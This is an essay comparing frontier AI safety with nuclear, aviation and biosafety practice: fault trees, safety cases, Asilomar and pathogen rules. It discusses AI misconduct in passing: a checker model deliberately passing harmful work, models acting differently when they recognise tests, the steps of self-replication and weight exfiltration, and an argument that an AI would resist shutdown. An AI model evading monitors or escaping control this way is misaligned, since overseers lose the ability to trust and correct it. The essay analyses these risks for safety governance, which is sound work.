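In October 2026 David Robinson announced in an essay in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these are growing as systems become more capable. One of his examples was the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

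Robinson wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". The Engadget report with this quote, Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026), presents his view as a call for regulation. But the quoted passages are mostly about how a laboratory should run itself, which a company could change without a new law. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he wants enough safeguards to keep an inevitable human error from becoming a disaster.

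Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That same week, the company shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests, so at least one of its existing checks could stop a release.

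Aviation began with trial and error. In 1908 Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration flight, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, was killed. The Wrights could not have learned how to build a safe aeroplane from any theory of the time, and today's low accident rates took decades of crashes and corrections. But investigators could study the wreckage after each crash, so Robinson's argument is strongest for failures that would allow no second chance.

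Hatz describes research on what AI governance can learn from domestic nuclear regulation as quite optimistic. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, for example, propose "affirmative safety", under which a developer has to show that certain risks are below a preset limit, so a regulator doesn't have to prove the system is dangerous. Others treat the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as models for a single outside body with deep technical expertise. Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which incidents they must report, and Trout draws on nuclear law for ways to assign liability and require insurance.

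### Defence in depth and the fault tree

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that no single failure is enough to cause a disaster. In a typical reactor, ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and a concrete containment building surrounds them all. Emergency cooling protects these barriers, and evacuation plans protect people if the barriers fail. Similarly, a frontier AI developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict its internet access, monitor it with a second model, and require a person to approve risky actions.

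Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often all the layers would fail. Suppose a reactor needs electric pumps to cool its fuel, even after it has shut down. The power normally comes from the grid, with two diesel generators in reserve. The numbers here are invented, but the method is the standard one:

1. The analyst chooses the event to prevent, which here is the loss of all power to the pumps. This is the top of a fault tree.
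2. She works backwards to its causes. The pumps lose power only if the grid fails *and* both generators fail, so an "AND" gate joins the three failures.
3. She does the same for each failure. A generator may fail because its starter jams *or* because its fuel is contaminated, so an "OR" gate joins those causes. She stops at parts whose failure rates she can find in operating records.
4. She combines the numbers. Small probabilities joined by "OR" roughly add up. Probabilities joined by "AND" multiply, provided the failures are independent.

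If the grid fails about once in ten years, and each generator fails to start 1 time in 100, the pumps lose all power about once in 100,000 years (1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100).

An event tree runs forwards from an event that starts an accident, such as the grid failure. It branches at each safeguard: whether the generators start, whether the crew restores power in time, whether the containment holds. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that outcome. A full assessment does this for many starting events and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in a melted core.

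### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the study, which analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100 reactors.

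Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. They expected most melts to kill few people, because the containment or the weather would limit the harm. In the executive summary, they gave 100 reactors together about the same chance as meteorites of killing 1,000 people or more, roughly one in a million per year. They estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

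In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. The group could not tell whether the estimates of accident probability were too high or too low. It criticised the statistics, the shortage of data and the handling of failures with a shared cause, but it endorsed fault trees and event trees and wanted regulators to use them more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

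Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The study had rated small leaks and human error as bigger contributors to risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. Its ranking of the dangers therefore held up better than its estimates of total risk. In 1988 the Commission asked every American plant to search for its own weak points in a similar way.

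AI developers might also use risk assessment to find weak points without trusting the final number. Classical risk assessment depends on analysts being able to list most of the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings, have opaque internal logic and can make errors that look like correct answers. They describe an adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, knowledge, access and the areas where it could do harm. Assessors then place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions, instead of deriving an exact probability from past failures. This makes the uncertainty easier to see, but the bands still depend on the assessors' judgment.

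### Core melts: the benchmark and the record

American regulators' benchmark for core damage is about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. By the mid-2020s the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the benchmark rate. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the rate is about 1 in 6,700. Including partial melts at some early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

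This doesn't show that plants are missing the benchmark today. The benchmark applies to American plants, which have had one of the five melts, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the worldwide record includes older designs. The number of accidents is also small. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, we would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and we would see three or more about a third of the time by chance. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of 1 in 20,000, we would see three or more about 8 per cent of the time. The record is therefore some evidence against applying the study's figure worldwide, but even after seventy years of nuclear power it is too small to determine the rate to within a factor of two.

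If 400 reactors exactly met the benchmark, there would still be a core melt about every 25 years. Regulators can tolerate that partly because other defences remain after a core melts. At Three Mile Island, the containment kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. If an AI failure could cause an existential catastrophe with no reliable defence left to prevent it, a rate that is acceptable for core damage would be far too high.

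### Barriers that fail together

The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded backup generators and electrical equipment. A fault tree that multiplied the generators' failure rates, as if the failures were independent, would have left out this common cause.

To see how much a shared cause matters, take the two generators again. Each fails 1 time in 100, so if they are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a bad delivery of fuel:

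- The shared cause strikes 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).
- The other failures, 0.009 for each generator, coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time.
- Together these make about 0.00108, or roughly 1 in 900.

In the earlier example, the pumps would now lose power about once in 9,000 years instead of once in 100,000. If losing power led to a core melt, the plant would go from comfortably meeting the benchmark to just missing it, even though neither generator had become less reliable.

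Adding a third identical generator barely helps, because the shared cause would disable that one too. The chance that all of them fail drops from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the share of common-cause failures, from a tenth to a twentieth, would cut the chance to about 1 in 1,700 with just two generators. Engineers therefore put backup systems in separate rooms, use different types of equipment and have different crews maintain them.

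The shared fraction is hard to estimate. When data were scarce, Rasmussen's team often took a midpoint between complete independence and complete dependence, a method the Lewis group criticised. For these generators, the two extremes are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and their geometric mean is 1 in 1,000. This is close to the answer above only because the example assumed a shared fraction of a tenth.

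### When one AI model checks another

Developers increasingly use one AI model to do a task and another to check it. If the two are copies or close relatives, several things could make both fail:

- Their training data may contain the same errors, or leave out the same subject.
- If human raters rewarded both for answers that merely sounded convincing, the checker may approve the sort of mistake that the worker makes.
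- An attacker's hidden instructions in a document may take over the worker and then the checker when it reads the same document.
- If training gave both of them the same misaligned aim, the checker might deliberately let harmful work pass.
- Engineers may run both on the same badly configured computer system.

Different models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

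The problem is older than language models. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. They ran each version on a million test cases and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, even when they work separately.

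If two models each failed 1 time in 100, and half of each model's failures had a cause shared with the other, they would fail together about 1 time in 200. Adding the second model would make the system only twice as safe, instead of the hundred times safer it would be if their failures were independent.

Developers can reduce the overlap by using a checker from another company, giving the checker different information, or adding a monitor that reads the worker's internal activity instead of its answers. Human reviewers can also check a sample. A weaker model may be less likely to share the worker's hidden aims, but it may also miss subtle problems. Developers can plant known errors to measure how often the worker and checker make the same unintentional mistakes. Deliberate cooperation is much harder to measure, because models that would cooperate in real use might not do so in a test.

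### Aviation certification

Before an airliner carries passengers, a regulator certifies its design. The manufacturer has to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Combinations of failures that could cause one must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) attributes that figure to expert consensus and calls for a similar public process to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The aviation experts had an accident record to start from. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The experts assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.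 *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that AI in emergency response or hospital triage has neither an accident record nor an agreed failure rate.

Testing can supply some of the missing numbers. If a system completes 30,000 independent trials without failing, and the trials are a fair sample of real use, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 time in 10,000. A developer could run that many short tests of an AI model in a day, which is an advantage over reactor engineers. But showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Deliberate misuse also doesn't resemble a random sample. Once one person finds a way past a model's refusals, thousands of others can repeat it, so a failure that was rare in testing may become routine.

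Aviation offers a partial answer, because its regulators do not require a measured failure rate for flight software either. Instead, manufacturers must write precise requirements, trace the code back to them and test it more strictly the more dangerous a failure would be. In 2021, Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wanted something similar for AI. In remarks quoted in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he called the rejection of other fields' safety practices a dumb mistake by very smart people, and imagined hundreds of pages specifying how a system should behave and which errors are acceptable.

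Such a document would be useful for an AI system with a narrow job, but it is much harder to write for one that can take on almost any task. Developers also cannot trace each requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers train a model by fitting it to data and have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. They find that nuclear power, aviation and three other sectors all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, and they want research into AI systems that could provide such guarantees.

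Certification can also fail when a design changes. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had given the software more control over the tail during development without fully reassessing the danger. An AI developer that gives a tested model new tools or wider access takes a similar risk.

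### Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It is attractive for AI because developers have to justify their own designs instead of following a fixed checklist that may soon be out of date. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has drafted examples. Some are arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and others are arguments that safeguards would contain the model even if it were misaligned.

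In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think these efforts have taken the method's name but left out much of what made it work. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case early in development and update it until the system retires. Most AI safety cases are about a finished model and rely on testers having found nothing badly wrong. The researchers point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, and that successful tests are only part of the evidence. They conclude that if AI developers leave out these techniques, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust AI safety cases.

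*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, then submit a risk assessment before training starts, and perhaps eventually wait for approval. This could address risks from theft or runaway behaviour during training, but the developer would have to predict the abilities of a model that does not yet exist.

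Safety cases can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases is bad for developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. But the Nimrod's safety case failed in an industry that understood the method well, so a sound method doesn't guarantee that AI companies would do better under commercial pressure.

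Another limitation, according to Touzet and colleagues, is that a safety case does not try to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They therefore want separate risk models to supply it with evidence. They also warn against treating scores on tests of dangerous abilities as measures of risk, since such scores are at best a guide to the hazard.

### What AI safety cases lack

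Even a careful safety case for frontier AI would lack three things that reactor engineers can usually rely on. The first is failure rates from long operation. Engineers know how often a type of pump fails because thousands of them have run for years. Frontier models accumulate operating experience much faster, with millions of users producing more interactions in a week than any team could review. This experience can show how often common failures occur, provided that someone detects them, but it provides little evidence about a takeover attempt or an attack that no one has yet tried.

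The second is a stable design. A reactor may run for forty years with the same basic design, while a frontier developer may replace its leading model within months. Developers could borrow from aviation by freezing a version, certifying it and reopening the safety case after any important change. They could also base more of the safety case on parts that change slowly, such as access controls and isolated computers. Both would take time, so a company that fears its rivals has an incentive to classify a change as unimportant and avoid the delay.

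The third is a component that behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, as a valve does. Robinson warns, according to Newtalk, that AI models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently once in use. If so, even an enormous number of successful tests might show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and clean their exhaust more thoroughly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions in ordinary traffic. AI developers can similarly monitor models in real use, build tests from real tasks, and look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception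 into code that investigators could eventually find, whereas a model may learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

Another response is to assume that the model will try to cause harm and base the safety case on the safeguards around it. In this approach, often called AI control, testers instruct a model to cause harm and see whether the monitors and restrictions stop it. The result is only reliable if the testers get the model to try as hard and as cleverly as it would in a real attempt, which becomes harder to establish as models become more capable than the people testing them.

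## The view that frontier AI is like dangerous biological research

When testers tell an AI model to cause harm, they deliberately create some of the danger they want to study. Biologists have argued about the same practice in their own field for decades, because sometimes the surest way to learn whether a microbe could start a pandemic is to make one that might.

People who compare frontier AI with this kind of research also point out that microbes and AI models can both multiply, and that nobody can recall either once it has spread widely. Unlike nuclear weapons, neither needs a uranium industry, so a few people might be enough to cause a disaster. In the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees worries about "small groups (or even a malign individual)" using biological or computer technology to devastate the world. If the comparison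 holds, the most important safeguards come early, in the laboratory or in a decision not to make something at all.

### Self-replication

An epidemic, like a nuclear chain reaction, grows as long as each case causes more than one other on average. If each person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. To keep spreading, the microbe needs only more people to infect.

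AI models have so far spread mostly because people copied them. To spread by itself, a model would have to get its weights out of its developer's computers, find money or stolen accounts, take over or rent machines with suitable chips, and keep the new copies running. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested models on such steps separately. The best models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Models have improved so much since then that these failures are weak evidence that current models would fail too.

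A running copy of a frontier model needs costly chips and electricity, which somebody owns and can switch off. That should make an AI outbreak slower than an epidemic and easier to find. But epidemics often fade as survivors become immune, while a stolen model file can sit on a disk for years at no cost, and copies of a capable model could cooperate to stay hidden. The analogy supports a warning that a release may be irreversible, but it can't be used to predict how fast an AI system would spread.

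### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

By the early 1970s biologists could splice together DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the work at a summer course, where it alarmed the microbiologist Robert Pollack. Laboratories commonly grew such DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so Pollack feared that researchers might give themselves cancer, and he telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

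Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee he chaired publicly asked scientists to pause certain kinds of recombinant DNA work. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume the work.

The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume under two principles, set out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Scientists should make containment part of the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. For minimal risks, ordinary good practice was enough, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. Low-risk work also required restricted access, and safety cabinets for procedures that release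 droplets into the air. For moderate risks, air pressure in the laboratory had to be lower than outside, so that air leaked inwards. High-risk laboratories needed airlocks, showers and treatment of everything that left the building.

The participants expected biological barriers to contribute even more to containment than these physical ones. Researchers would use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and would carry the new genes on pieces of DNA that could not move into other hosts. Combining physical and biological barriers is good defence in depth because they fail for different reasons. If a careless worker carries bacteria past an airlock, a weakened strain will still die outside the laboratory. The participants insisted that scientists test such strains rigorously before relying on them. For one grade of weakened host, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later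 required that no more than 1 cell in 100 million maintain the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions.

Some experiments had to be postponed, including those that used toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. The scientists acknowledged that their risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and that later evidence might raise or lower them.

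The NIH turned the principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH then tested one of the feared accidents by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. In most versions of the test the mice stayed uninfected, and in the rest the spliced DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records that no such experiment had done harm by January 1979, when the NIH eased the rules for *E. coli*, and that three decades of research produced no accidental epidemic. The precautions probably delayed the science by two or three years at most.

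On its own, the clean safety record of recombinant DNA research could mean either that containment worked or that the research was never very dangerous. The mouse experiment favoured the second explanation. Nobody had evidence in 1974 that the fear was exaggerated, as some people now say it was.

AI researchers have openly borrowed from Asilomar. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a case study of the conference by Katja Grace. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that Grace wanted to find out whether the familiar story of scientists heading off a danger was true, and what it might teach people working on AI. Two years later AI researchers met at Asilomar and endorsed 23 principles. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

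### Ferrets, flu and the rules on enhanced pathogens

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which spread flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams made a virus that might cause a pandemic in order to find out whether H5N1 could ever cause one, and which changes in the wild virus should worry health officials.

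US government advisers first asked the journals to withhold key details, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers had meanwhile halted such work voluntarily. The halt lasted until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Experts disagreed widely about the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, given the precautions in his own laboratory, a pandemic would be expected about once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, largely because Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the record of laboratories in general and Fouchier relied on the design of his own.

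American rules have changed repeatedly since then:

- In September 2014 the government told federally funded institutions to watch for research that others could misuse. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reports that this covered 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.
- In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for "gain-of-function" work that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous.
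- In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause and added a layer of review, as described in The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).
- In May 2024 the White House widened the reviews, partly because of COVID-19 and US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).
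- In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy, and the NIH began ending or suspending projects the next month, as it announced in NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025).

The United States Government (2026) published that stricter policy on 20 July 2026. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it escape immunity, and re-creating an extinct one. An independent board must review projects that come close to meeting these criteria. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work at institutions that receive no federal money, though officials are considering how to cover it.

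Previous rules mostly relied on lists of microbes. The new one applies according to what an experiment might produce, so it can cover unlisted dangers, but researchers have to guess how officials will interpret it. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, says in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the outcome could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In late November the NIH was still holding flagged projects until it had its own detailed rules, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*.

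### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Handedness affects how many of them fit together, just as it affects whether a glove fits a hand. Living things on Earth build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes mirror life as strictly hypothetical for now.

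Chemists have good reasons to make individual mirror molecules. The enzymes that cut up ordinary proteins in the body can't easily grip mirror ones, so a mirror drug might last longer in a patient. The same property could be disastrous in a cell that multiplies. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and cut proteins into pieces to mount a full response. Both steps might work badly against a mirror bacterium. Viruses and single-celled predators limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria in soil and water, but the viruses probably couldn't infect a mirror cell and the predators might not be able to digest it. A mirror bacterium that found enough food could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

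The main uncertainty is whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food, since it could not use much of what ordinary bacteria eat. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the scientists who examined the question concluded that these might be enough.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror life in *Science*. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. The group thought that making one was probably at least a decade away, argued that nobody should try unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, and asked funders to refuse support. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers in other countries then took up the subject. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, later told *Nature* that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life would be "a very, very bad idea".

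Scientists have since held international meetings on where to stop, and the US National Academies have considered the question. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms is prohibited research, so federal agencies can't fund it. No government has yet outlawed it altogether, and scientists disagree about whether a ban now would be premature. Others are working on ways to detect a mirror organism if one ever appeared, a possibility Nield (2026) covers in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

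### How scientists judged dangers before they existed

Mirror bacteria don't exist, so the case against them is entirely a prediction, but the chemistry behind it is solid. Mirror molecules behave towards each other just as ordinary ones do, so a complete mirror cell with suitable food should live. Researchers can also check parts of the argument safely. For example, they can observe enzymes failing to break down a mirror protein without risking an outbreak, because the protein can't multiply. These are the causal links that Hesse wanted from an analogy, and they explain how 38 people could make a persuasive case.

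The biologists at Asilomar had less theory, but they knew the organisms they were combining. They could rank an experiment by the worst harm its organisms were known to cause, start with harmless organisms, and correct the ranking as they went.

Scientists knew how deadly the natural H5N1 virus was, but to learn whether it could spread through the air between mammals, they had to create a version that did. Serious debate over rules began only after two laboratories had made such a version.

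AI developers have something like Asilomar's gradual approach, because they can study small models before training large ones. Trends across model sizes predict average performance fairly well, but they predict particular dangerous skills much less reliably. Like the flu researchers, developers often find out whether a model has a dangerous skill only after they have made it. There is also a theoretical argument that a system with almost any long-term aim would have a reason to keep people from switching it off. That argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it has far less support than the chemistry of mirror molecules.

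A difference in timing weakens the parallel between AI Safety Levels and biosafety levels. A microbiologist knows which microbe is arriving and picks the laboratory beforehand, whereas an AI developer may learn which level a model needs only when it is running on the company's computers. The cautious response is to prepare for the level above the one expected, but that takes time and money.

### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

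A small community made the 1974 pause possible. The leading molecular biologists mostly knew each other, and many depended on public grants, so a rule from the NIH applied to most of them. AI research involves far more people, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so their chief executives could all meet in one room. However, these companies have no common funder that can hold them to an agreement.

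Commercial pressure was light in 1975. The Asilomar statement noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet, and few private laboratories used them. Mirror bacteria have no market either. A voluntary pause is much harder for AI companies to start and keep because they would be giving up revenue and perhaps their lead.

Mirror life research has a fairly clear stopping point because chemists can make useful mirror molecules and stop well before making a living cell, although people disagree about which intermediate steps are too close. AI has no similar gap between useful and dangerous work, since general ability rises with each model. Proposed limits, such as fully automated AI research or a model that can copy itself without help, each cover a range of abilities more than an exact point. An inexact limit can still be useful. Asilomar's 10-litre limit was somewhat arbitrary,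 but it gave people a number they could follow.

The comparison is weakest on containment. Microbiologists could put a vast number of weakened bacteria in a flask, count the survivors and compare the result with a standard. A capable model, unlike bacteria, might recognise the test and plan an escape. Weakened strains were also nearly as useful to geneticists as healthy ones, but isolating a model removes much of its value because customers want AI agents that can browse the internet and operate real systems.

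For AI, biological barriers may be a more useful precedent than airlocks. A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, so that the model is less harmful even if someone steals it. As at Asilomar, testers would have to check that the gap lasts, for example by measuring how much of the missing skill further training restores. This approach is promising for knowledge of pathogens, but much less so for planning or writing software, because a useful agent needs those abilities.

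Frontier AI therefore looks more like flu research after 2011 than recombinant DNA research in 1974. The capability already exists in part, respected experts disagree widely about the risk, and officials keep rewriting the rules while the work goes on. The mirror-life precedent may still apply to particular systems that nobody has built, if people can describe them clearly enough to refuse to build them.

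### Misuse and the public

Asilomar dealt with the risk of accidents. Its organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and its summary contains no measures against anyone deliberately causing an epidemic. Using weakened strains in laboratories does not stop an attacker from choosing a healthy one. The Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and no guideline on laboratory practice could have restrained it. A frontier AI developer's internal precautions have the same limit, because they do not bind someone who steals its model or a rival that releases a similar one to everyone.

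The meeting also left out the public, who soon objected. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised debate on banning the research at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry* (2015). The mayor warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory". The universities agreed to pause the riskier work while eight citizens studied it. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the council then let the research go ahead under standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

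Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH should not both fund the research and regulate it. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, had doubts about putting lay members on the agency's advisory committee, but came to think that they had calmed the dispute. Chargaff's objection applies more strongly to AI companies that write their own safety rules, because they profit from the product. The Cambridge episode gives these companies little reason to fear that ordinary people, given time and evidence, will forbid everything.

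### Benefits and dangers from the same capability

Biologists have often separated the useful part of a technology from the dangerous part. Drug makers can use mirror molecules without creating mirror bacteria, and by 1978 scientists had used a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* to make human insulin. This separation is harder for research on enhanced pathogens. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease.

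With AI the separation is harder still, because the same biological skill can be used for medicine or for an attack. An agent that can work for days without supervision is valuable for the same reason it would be difficult to control. Supporters of the biological comparison can answer that controls don't have to restrict the capability itself. Developers can offer advanced biological help only to people they have checked, and society can control the step from a design to a real organism.

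American policy already leans that way. The July 2026 rules generally exempt purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, and apply once someone proposes to make such an agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new group of officials will monitor AI in biology, and that the policy does not bar funding for it. From July 2027, NIH-funded laboratories must also buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow federal screening rules. These checks could stop some attackers who have a capable model and a plan. They would not stop a misaligned system that does harm entirely through computers, because it would not need to order DNA.

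## The view that the danger lies in society's own weaknesses

Some researchers think that people who worry about existential catastrophe focus too much on single threats, such as an AI or a microbe, that could end the world, and neglect society's weaknesses, which determine how much harm any hazard does. For example, screening DNA orders might stop one engineered virus, but it would not strengthen the hospitals, food supplies and governments that would have to cope with the next one. If these researchers are right, AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without becoming superintelligent, by straining already fragile societies.

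The Irish famine of the 1840s shows how much such weaknesses matter. Potato blight spread across northern Europe in 1845. In Ireland, millions of poor people ate little besides potatoes, mostly of one variety, and government relief was badly inadequate. About a million people died. The same blight led to perhaps a tenth as many deaths in the rest of Europe.

### A typology of vulnerabilities and exposures

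The term "existential vulnerability" comes mainly from Liu and colleagues, who first published their typology in 2018. They argue that even a minor shock could start an existential catastrophe if the vulnerability or exposure were bad enough, an outcome they call a "boring apocalypse". They draw on Jared Diamond, who describes civilisations declining slowly through many interacting causes, and Niall Ferguson, who describes civilisations that seemed stable until a slight disturbance brought them down. Both accounts can be right if slow decay goes unnoticed until a disturbance causes collapse.

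The typology has four classes of vulnerability and four of exposure, based on how people came to have them:

| How it arises | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| From existing at all (ontological) | People need an almost constant supply of food, water and air | Everyone lives on a planet that asteroids can hit |
| From inaction, or as an indirect effect (passive vulnerability, indirect exposure) | Nobody has deployed a defence against asteroids | Societies develop synthetic biology for good purposes, which opens new routes to harm |
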